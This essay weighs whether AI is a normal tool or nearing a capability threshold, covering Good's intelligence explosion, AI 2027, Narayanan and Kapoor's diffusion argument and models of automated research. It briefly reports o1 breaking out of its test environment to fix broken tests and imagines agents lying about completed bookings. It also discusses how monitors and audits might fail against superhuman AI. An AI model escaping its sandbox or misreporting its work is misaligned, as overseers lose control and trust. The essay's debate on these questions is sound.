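# Is AI a Useful Tool or Close to a New Capability Threshold?

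## What the tool view and the threshold view claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes software, helps doctors check a diagnosis and proves theorems, and researchers disagree about what kind of technology it is. Some hold the tool view, that AI is powerful but ordinary, like electricity or the internet. On this view, AI affects the world through the people and organisations that adopt it, and people can keep it under control by ordinary means. Others hold the threshold view, that AI is approaching a level of capability beyond which progress, impact or risk changes in kind, and electricity and the internet are no longer a guide.

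What people should do now depends on which view is right. On the tool view, most of the work lies in deployment. Firms reorganise around the technology, regulators watch for harms and repair them, and there is time to learn from mistakes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known statement in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable AI would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal. On the threshold view, there may not be time to learn from mistakes. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could not agree how likely a runaway acceleration of AI progress was, but the workshop report concluded that the possibility called for immediate preparation.

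Vocabulary makes the dispute harder to follow. In September 2026 President Trump argued before the United Nations General Assembly for renaming advanced AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objected that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and lead them to worry about the wrong things. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to "tool". Both "tool" and "threshold" combine several claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

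### What "tool" can mean

Calling AI a tool can mean that it acts only when someone uses it and has no aims of its own, like a screwdriver. It can also mean that AI's effects on society depend on human decisions to adopt it, however the system works internally. Narayanan and Kapoor use the second meaning. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and in a footnote they leave open whether an individual user does better to think of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern.

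An AI system can easily fit one of these meanings and not another. Suppose an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a goal, could run a hospital's drug purchasing from start to finish. It would be much more than a simple tool, but it might still spread only as fast as procurement rules, liability law and pharmacists' trust allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) illustrates how slow institutions can be with the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the downsides of not modernising have become obvious.

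An older dispute was only about the machine. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counter-example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its probable effects and other actions that score well.

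A programmer who can separate a program's calculation from what happens next can choose a harmless use for the result. Almost all software at the time allowed this, so Karnofsky pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as working in tool mode by default. He described AGI as a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Some had told him that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore any theory of safe agents the institute produced, and that the remedy was security against such people.

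The race is a stronger objection than that answer allows, because ordinary competition can drive it even if no one is reckless, as the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Taking the person out removes the limit. Something similar happened in chess played by teams of people and programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

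Gwern also argued that agents end up more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to compute will learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also choose only to report, so in principle it should match a tool at every task, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting does not help. Gwern acknowledged that law and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

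Gwern has been right about the technology, since agents are now ordinary commercial products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book that holds a severe form of the threshold view, says companies build agents because customers want them. The page also argues that training a system to be more effective makes it more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That example shows resourcefulness on an assigned task, which is much more than Google Maps does but less than having an aim of its own. "Just a tool", in Karnofsky's sense, no longer describes the leading products. This does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the tool view, because their view is about adoption, and Gwern's concession about law and fear is a concession on that point.

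Tool-like AI does not rule out a threshold either. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a collection of services such as translation, chip design and software testing. These services would produce agents, among other things, but would not need them to improve. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks: developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can take over any given human task, it can in the end take over all of these, and the services that build AI would then improve themselves at a pace with "no obvious limits". The argument does not establish when this would happen, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to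 come". But it does show that someone can consistently believe both that AI has no aims and that it is close to a threshold.

### What "threshold" can mean

The feedback Drexler described goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that spending many times as much would probably produce the intelligence of a baby, and that a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

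Three years later, Good gave the argument its famous form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo's retelling omits that condition. The novelist Vernor Vinge included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits.

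"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument shows that the next machine would be better, but not by how much or how soon. Each design might take longer than the last, or need more chips and experiments than anyone has. Researchers use models of automated research to try to work this out. In 1962, Good had described another possibility, in which machines might reach a ceiling and turn out "merely fantastically useful". They would retrieve information, translate, and write uninspired music and poetry at great speed, and they would still transform research and trade. This is close to the tool view, though Good set out the threshold view in the same essay and considered it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist.

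Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine combines parity with top humans and the automation of AI research. In its strongest version, parity means AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as the best people at virtually everything, and does so faster and more cheaply. Automating AI research requires much less. A system could be excellent at designing AI but very bad at nursing or diplomacy, so AI research might be automated before AI reaches parity. People who speak of a threshold most often mean the automation of AI research.

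Even within research, people tend to conflate several steps. In a 2026 note, Narayanan insisted on distinguishing between delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement (a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve further ones) and an intelligence explosion. He wrote that many companies and teams now have AI write practically all their code but still need software engineers. He expects that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs "won't lead to any kind of discontinuity", because people will still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

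Some thresholds concern a particular hazard, such as the skill needed to break into well-defended computers. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026 alone, and counts this among the reasons to take rapid progress seriously. AI can pose this kind of hazard without reaching parity, improving itself or acting as an agent, since a perfectly obedient program is dangerous in the hands of an attacker. However, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, observed that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centres on self-improvement, and he has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

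Other people use "threshold" for a visible break in a trend, as when some measure of ability that used to double every year starts to double every four months. A threshold in effects can occur without such a break. In the trading system described earlier, a person takes half the time. Doubling the software's speed makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast as it was at the start. Making the software ten times as fast raises that to 1.8, and a hundred times as fast raises it to 1.98. Anyone watching only the output would conclude that progress had stalled. Then the firm decides that the software is reliable enough to run without the person, and the process becomes two hundred times as fast as it was at the start, although the software did not improve suddenly that day. Where the law keeps the person in place, even a dramatic break in the software's own trend will barely show outside the laboratory.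 A large part of the disagreement is about whether that last human step will disappear, in how many lines of work, and how soon.

### Why the two views are hard to combine

People who hold the two views can agree about nearly everything AI does today but differ over the reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. Electricity and the internet suggest decades of gradual adoption, while Vinge's comparison to humans and rabbits suggests no adoption schedule. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens argued that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong to conclude from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first. This objection is logically sound, and the trading firm illustrates it. But it doesn't support the threshold view, because technologies that remain ordinary also begin gradually.

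Each view's time scale and policy follow from its reference class. *AI 2027* presents a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. Someone who expects a century of technical progress within a decade will want restrictions on development before that progress starts. Choosing a date halfway between the two forecasts does not settle the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about causes. If the main limits on AI lie outside it, in institutions and in the physical world, then better AI does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two accounts risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and they accept that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong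 wholesale.

Williams takes a more promising approach, splitting the threshold view into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. Each combines a direction with a claim about speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale but not the direction. Many people could accept that, but a government would still not know whether it has three years or thirty to prepare.

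Another compromise is that AI is a tool until it reaches a threshold and something else afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than their title suggests. They write "We do not know" about what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, and they grant in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In a 2026 note, Narayanan adds that the balance of control between people and AI could break if the loop of self-improvement becomes fully closed.

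The sequence may well be true, but it fits almost any present evidence. Its proponents can take slow adoption to mean that the threshold lies ahead, an AI's proof of a famous theorem to mean that it is getting closer, and a disappointing new model to mean that it has not arrived yet. To make the claim testable, they would have to say which capability they mean, by what date they expect it, and what outsiders should be able to see a year beforehand.

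The tool view is also somewhat hard to test against new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it is about how slowly AI has an impact, not how slowly it is invented. They admit that opposing worldviews can each seem true by definition to the people who hold them. CSET likewise warned that new data may not resolve the disagreement about automated research, because each view comes with its own assumptions about how AI research works.

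### The likelihood ratio

What remains possible is to ask of each observation how probable it was if the threshold view is true, and how probable it was if the tool view is true. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. It says how far the observation should move someone who was undecided, by a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

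Some invented figures show how much different events should change a person's mind. Suppose the person starts out thinking the two views are equally likely, and next year's models then beat this year's on the standard tests. If the chance of that was 90% under the threshold view and 80% under the tool view, the ratio is 1.125, and the person's probability for the threshold view rises only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose instead that a laboratory's rate of progress triples within a year without extra staff or chips. If the chance of that was 40% under the threshold view and 5% under the tool view, the ratio is 8, and the probability rises from 50% to 89%. The tripling is much stronger evidence, even though it was less likely under both views.

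A failed prediction also changes the odds, though not always by the same amount as a successful one. The models' improvement raised the odds of the threshold view only slightly, but if they had not improved, the ratio would have been 10% to 20%, which would have halved those odds. If the laboratory's progress does not triple, the ratio is 60% to 95%, and the probability of the threshold view falls to 39%.

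The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting probability. Williams gives the usual reason for starting low: the threshold view predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. A reader who starts at 5% and then sees the eightfold observation ends at about 30%, still doubtful, but with too high a probability to ignore the threshold view. Evidence cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, who was a Bayesian, assigned a small positive probability even to the existence of God so that he could learn from any new data.

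Ratios multiply only when the observations are independent. Three benchmarks that all rise because one company released one better model are closer to a single observation than to three. The method also penalizes vague views. The probabilities a view assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a view that allows for every outcome can't assign much probability to any one of them, and it becomes less credible relative to any rival that assigned a higher probability to what actually happened.

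## Two rival essays of 2025 and the statement their authors signed together

Two essays came out two weeks apart in April 2025 and became the best-known statements of the two views. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean imagined AI companies automating their own research and soon afterwards reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to transform society. The timing was a coincidence, and neither essay is a reply to the other. But both trace, step by step, how better AI would change the world, so readers can see where the two accounts diverge.

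### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. Evidence can count against the description and the prediction, which they present as the median outcome without giving probabilities. The prescription is advice, but it also supports the prediction, because they expect people to stay in control partly by choosing to. For example, a government that handed its power grid to an autonomous system would be ignoring their advice and also undermining their prediction.

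The prediction rests on a theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy, along with the changes in work, organisation and law that they require. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and listed what slows each stage.

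| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The last stretch of product development; unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
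| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A better model can therefore go unused. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence for slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. OpenAI removed the obstacle by changing the product, and users had to learn very little.

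Slow adoption also holds back invention, because some lessons come only from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That loop took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers had to expand testing cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving. Much of what an organisation knows is also secret or unwritten, so a model can't learn it from the internet.

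The electrification of factories is their historical model for the last row of the table. Some owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, left the rest of the factory as it was, and were disappointed by the savings. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, plenty of entrepreneurs still chose steam until about 1910. Small electric motors could deliver power exactly where and when workers needed it, but owners had to rethink the whole factory to take advantage of this. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified in the early 1900s raised their productivity relative to those who did not. Even so, electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing took three decades to climb from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930.

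The same history includes a sudden jump in productivity. For some three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. A sudden jump in productivity long after an invention is therefore consistent with the tool view, and would not by itself show that AI had crossed a threshold.

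Reliability is the main obstacle to turning a capable model into a useful product. If an agent gets each step of a fifty-step job right 99% of the time and nobody corrects its errors, it will finish without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Such an agent looks excellent in a demonstration but is unusable for payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms.

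They also think that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure well what people take them to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but, as Narayanan put it in his slides, a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. The exam rewards recall, which is what language models are best at. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is a general problem. Tasks that a computer can mark are usually self-contained, whereas professional work depends on context, so benchmarks tend to make AI look closer to doing that work than it is.

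Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people would stay in charge of even very advanced AI by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, despite having almost the same genes, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions, and AI adds to the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI, except at tasks like chess where computation is decisive. Election outcomes, for example, depend so much on chance that a trained team may already predict them about as well as anyone can. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are among the essay's most testable claims, since a forecasting tournament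 could refute the first within a few years.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people can control an AI without relying on it to have good values. Auditors test a system before and after its release, and monitors watch it while it runs. Fail-safes stop it when it leaves set limits. Under the principle of least privilege, it gets only the access its job requires, so an assistant that drafts invoices has no authority to pay them. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think the market will encourage this, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

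### How *AI 2027* gets there sooner

*AI 2027* begins with AI as a useful tool for programmers. Coding agents take over more and more of the programming at an AI company, which speeds up research, though not dramatically, because people still have to do the rest. Then AI learns to do the rest as well, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Once no step has to wait for a person, better AI speeds up the whole process. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, gives an example of how this could work in the scenario. Many superhuman AI researchers watch every training experiment, stop the unpromising ones early and move the computing power to better ones. The improved methods produce a more capable AI, which does better research, and the cycle repeats until the AI is superintelligent.

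The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave its reasons in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It expected such a loop to begin within two to ten years. It argued that slow diffusion does little to stop the loop, because the scenario depends on only a few adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models. Once they have superintelligence, it can help them with obstacles outside the companies, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

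In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI has to be deployed in the world and learn from it before it can become extremely capable, whereas in *AI 2027* it becomes extremely capable inside a few companies, and most of its effects on the world come afterwards. The essays also differ in purpose. *AI 2027* is only a prediction, and its authors stress that they do not endorse the choices people make in it.

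A sequence like this is less likely than any single step in it. If each of four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 24% chance, which is still high enough to plan for. The argument is weakest at the step from AI that writes code to AI that does research, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup as long as some of the work still needs a person.

### Is electricity the right comparison?

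Factory owners had to rearrange their factories around the electric motor, but AI might adapt to the way people already work. *Lab vs. Life* raises this as a likely objection from people who expect fast progress, and the AI Futures Project makes a version of it. The argument is that AI is general enough, and enough like a person, that a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without new machinery or a training course. If so, the kind of delay seen with electrification could largely disappear.

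The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a survey by the American Medical Association. It found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the surveys counted different things as use. Even the higher figure concerns early adoption. Doctors can privately check a treatment plan without going through the hospital's purchasing committee, but the hospital still employs the same staff and the doctors are still liable for mistakes.

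Narayanan and Kapoor add that computers have already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the remaining delays come from regulation and other outside constraints. Even an AI that fits perfectly into an office cannot change the law. In legal work, faster drafting can also cancel itself out if both sides of a case use it to file more documents. A new company, however, has no old office to reorganise. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, as an example of how an aggressive entrant might force cautious competitors to follow. The electricity comparison therefore seems strongest in medicine or aviation, where the law requires a responsible person, and weakest in work like software or marketing, which almost anyone is allowed to start doing.

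*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) makes a more radical objection, arguing that cars transformed transport but did not change how baristas make coffee, whereas AI could in principle do anything. If AI creates new jobs, as factory automation did, it can do those jobs too, and any that follow. This conclusion follows if AI does everything better than people and if whoever does a job better ends up doing it. But the first premise is most of what the two sides dispute, and the second leaves out price, law and customers who want a human being. The blogger concedes that some customers do, but thinks the demand for human-made things is tiny.

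oliviahelens complains that reasoning from past technologies, taken to its limit, would mean that no change can ever be greater than all earlier ones. That is right as a warning against certainty. It doesn't show that AI is the exception, and a long run of predicted revolutions that turned out ordinary remains a reason to start with a low probability.

### Does progress in the laboratory need the outside world?

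The strongest case against *AI 2027* is that AI research can't supply everything an AI needs to learn. Knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not let those experiments increase as fast as computers can plan them. The AI Futures Project replies that future AI may learn as much from each example as a person does. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, it argues, while self-driving software took two decades because it learned less from each example. The group adds that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from.

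Better learning would help, but it would not remove the need for proof. Suppose a regulator will license driverless taxis only if they cause a serious crash less than once in a million trips. To be 95% confident of that, it needs about three million trips without such a crash. An AI that learned to drive in twenty hours would need the same number, but a thousand taxis making twenty trips a day would complete them in five months. Waiting for real-world feedback therefore need not take decades, though much depends on how soon someone allows the first thousand taxis onto the road. A drug trial is harder to speed up, since extra patients do not make a slow disease develop faster.

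The objection is weakest when applied to AI research itself. A new training method can be tested on a computer, and a failed experiment wastes money but hurts nobody. For this case, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue instead that researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers, so AI could produce research faster without producing better ideas. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but sees no reason to expect it to be decisive.

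Even if AI methods improved without limit, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI's effects to come slowly, because they think both its benefits and its dangers come from deployment, where the main obstacles lie outside AI. They think intelligence does not remove obstacles of this kind. The AI Futures Project directly disagrees, and thinks a sufficiently capable AI could persuade officials, plan factories and find ways around such obstacles.

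Their critics consider that implausible. The AI Futures Project argues that a vague concept can still be useful. "Size" is also hard to define across a snake, a balloon and a person, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. It sees no reason why ability should peak at the level of the best people. oliviahelens objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the person. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability has always come from tools, so leaving them out would be arbitrary. A fairer test would compare a team of people and AI with the same AI working alone. If the people make no difference to the result, as eventually happened in chess, they still have authority over the AI but no longer contribute any skill.

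The two sides disagree about control because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and restricted access work for AI of roughly human ability, but compares relying on them against superintelligence to using ordinary internet security against a national intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling AI without alignment (giving it the right aims) does not seem particularly hard. Each position is reasonable given its holders' expectations about AI, so evidence that audits work on today's systems does little to settle the dispute.

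The diffusion argument does not rule out sudden harm from criminals and hostile states because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a May 2026 essay, an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Whether AI then does great harm depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. A reader can therefore accept that AI will change employment slowly and still worry about a sudden rise in hacking.

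### What they agreed on in November 2025

Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended CSET's workshop in July 2025. Over two days, participants looked for strong disagreements between the camps in their predictions about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the authors together and drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until it represented their views.

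They used the term strong AGI for AI that matches top humans in the strongest sense, including in the ability to adapt to new tasks. They agreed that before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly be a tool and will not work by itself for long periods. Industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to others. Automating part of AI research will speed up the research overall, but not dramatically.

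They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that their view would then have failed or lost its usefulness. This concession is smaller than it looks, because if an AI is better than people at moving to new tasks, then almost by definition people have no obvious new work to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through contact with the real world, and that their framework might still help if this happened slowly.

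The dividing line, strong AGI, leaves out an AI that could automate AI research but is poor at much else. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors say that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. The two sides therefore agree less about the stage at which progress in the *AI 2027* scenario begins to accelerate.

The most specific predictions concern benchmarks. The signatories expected AI to match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks in the next few years. They thought a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and SWE-Bench, a set of software problems. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs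 for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team acknowledged a gap between benchmark performance and useful work but thought it was smaller, and regarded some tests of AI research skill as important evidence.

None of the signatories would be that surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They compared AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure but will not send the customer to London. AI might get confused by the website, fail to make the booking and then lie about having made it. They also thought AI might still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand a very high level of assurance.

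They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025. Strong AGI would probably not have arrived, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* authors agreed with this "only barely", since their median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035. Both groups expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet in the longer run.

A prediction that both sides share can still help choose between them if one side is more confident in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that Narayanan and Kapoor gave a 10% chance to AI discovering new science independently before 2029, and the *AI 2027* authors gave 40%. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in favour of the threshold view. If it did not, the ratio would be 60% to 90%, or about 0.67, which would shift the odds modestly the other way. The predictions about benchmarks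 and flights are weaker tests, because a statement that something is possible, or would not be surprising, is compatible with almost any result.

On policy, the signatories agreed that:

- Researchers have not solved alignment. It deserves investment, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if alignment fails.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.
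- Developers of the most advanced AI should disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need stronger protection.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to track AI, evaluate models and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide themselves.
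- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, although nobody should force it into everything as fast as possible.
- Rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Governments should look out for it, and information about capabilities, safety tests and incidents should reach the public quickly.

This is a substantial list for people who disagree so widely about the future, but it leaves open how much protection the measures offer. *AI 2027* predicts that every control except alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so in that scenario the list helps only temporarily. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it could work indefinitely.

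### "Unless and until"

Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected jobs to change radically and hoped that people and AI would together achieve a kind of "co-superintelligence".

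The condition makes the thesis narrower than it was in September 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor's guide applied the core of the thesis even to "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement in AI capabilities" and hedged this only in a footnote. Stating a theory's limits is normally good practice. Someone planning next year's hospital budget can use the framework without an opinion on superintelligence, and it would be unfair to expect a theory of how technologies spread to also predict an event unlike any in its evidence.

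"Discontinuity" has no agreed meaning. The AI Futures Project says its own forecast contains none, because its curves are continuous even where they become extremely steep. If Narayanan meant the word literally, everything in *AI 2027* could happen without meeting his condition. If he meant any dramatic acceleration, he would need to say how much counts. Otherwise a defender of the framework could wait to see what happens and call the change a discontinuity only if the framework had failed.

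On 9 October 2026 Narayanan appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show* in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, asked whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or close enough to past revolutionary technologies that people have a road map for it. The episode's title repeats the essay's distinction between intelligence and power, which is hard to reconcile with the July wording. If power depends on access and institutions, the framework should still hold after a sudden rise in AI's intelligence. If it would not, then enough intelligence does bring power, and Narayanan's disagreement with *AI 2027* is mainly about how likely such a rise is.

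With this condition, the framework no longer covers recursive self-improvement, so it can't support a claim that governments need not prepare for it. To make that claim, Narayanan needs a separate argument that recursive self-improvement is unlikely or would be manageable. He dealt with this in a separate part of his keynote, on why he isn't losing sleep over it.

His claim about laboratory milestones is much easier to refute. If a company automated its research and mass unemployment followed within months, the claim would be false, whatever anyone called the event. He and Kapoor are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They accept that crossing those thresholds would challenge their theory far more than benchmark scores do. The test would then be how long a job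 takes to change after an AI becomes able to do it reliably. A delay of many years would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, but they would find it very hard to explain a delay of only a few months, repeated across several regulated industries.

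## Whether automating AI research would speed it up without limit

Narayanan's framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement arrives, and *AI 2027* depends on it arriving. How likely that is depends on how the pace of AI research changes as AI does more of it. Researchers from leading AI companies, policy experts and forecasters discussed this at a closed-door CSET workshop in July 2025. Participants confirmed that the companies already used their best models to build better ones. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Participants disagreed about where this would lead.

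### Four models of automated research

*When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), notes that participants easily talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. It describes four. In the explosive model, AI begins by making research perhaps 20% more productive. Better AI then takes on harder tasks, and research becomes ten, a hundred and eventually a thousand times as productive as people alone could make it. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but the faster research soon finds ways to automate them, and human involvement falls towards zero.

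The second model starts the same way, with AI doing more and more of the research, but a given amount of work and computing power yields too little improvement to drive the next round, and capabilities level off. In the third, named after Amdahl's law, AI never learns to do certain parts of the job, such as devising a whole research programme or operating a data centre, and those parts limit how fast research can go.

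In the fourth model, the expanding pie, AI takes over some tasks, but people find that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make. A team that used to run five experiments a week might get a thousand results every morning, and someone would have to decide which of the odd ones deserved a month of attention. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Only the explosive model leads to the threshold that *AI 2027* describes. If a company announced that AI did nearly all its research, that would also fit the fizzle model, and a year of very rapid progress would also fit the expanding pie model.

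### What one slow task can do

Amdahl's law, which limited the trading firm's speed in the earlier example, has a short formula. If p is the share of research time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. Of every 100 hours of research, the 40 spent coding shrink to 4, so the same work takes 64 hours and research goes 1.56 times as fast. If coding becomes instant, the other 60 hours remain, and research goes 1.67 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over work that fills at least 90% of research time, and for a hundredfold speedup, at least 99%.

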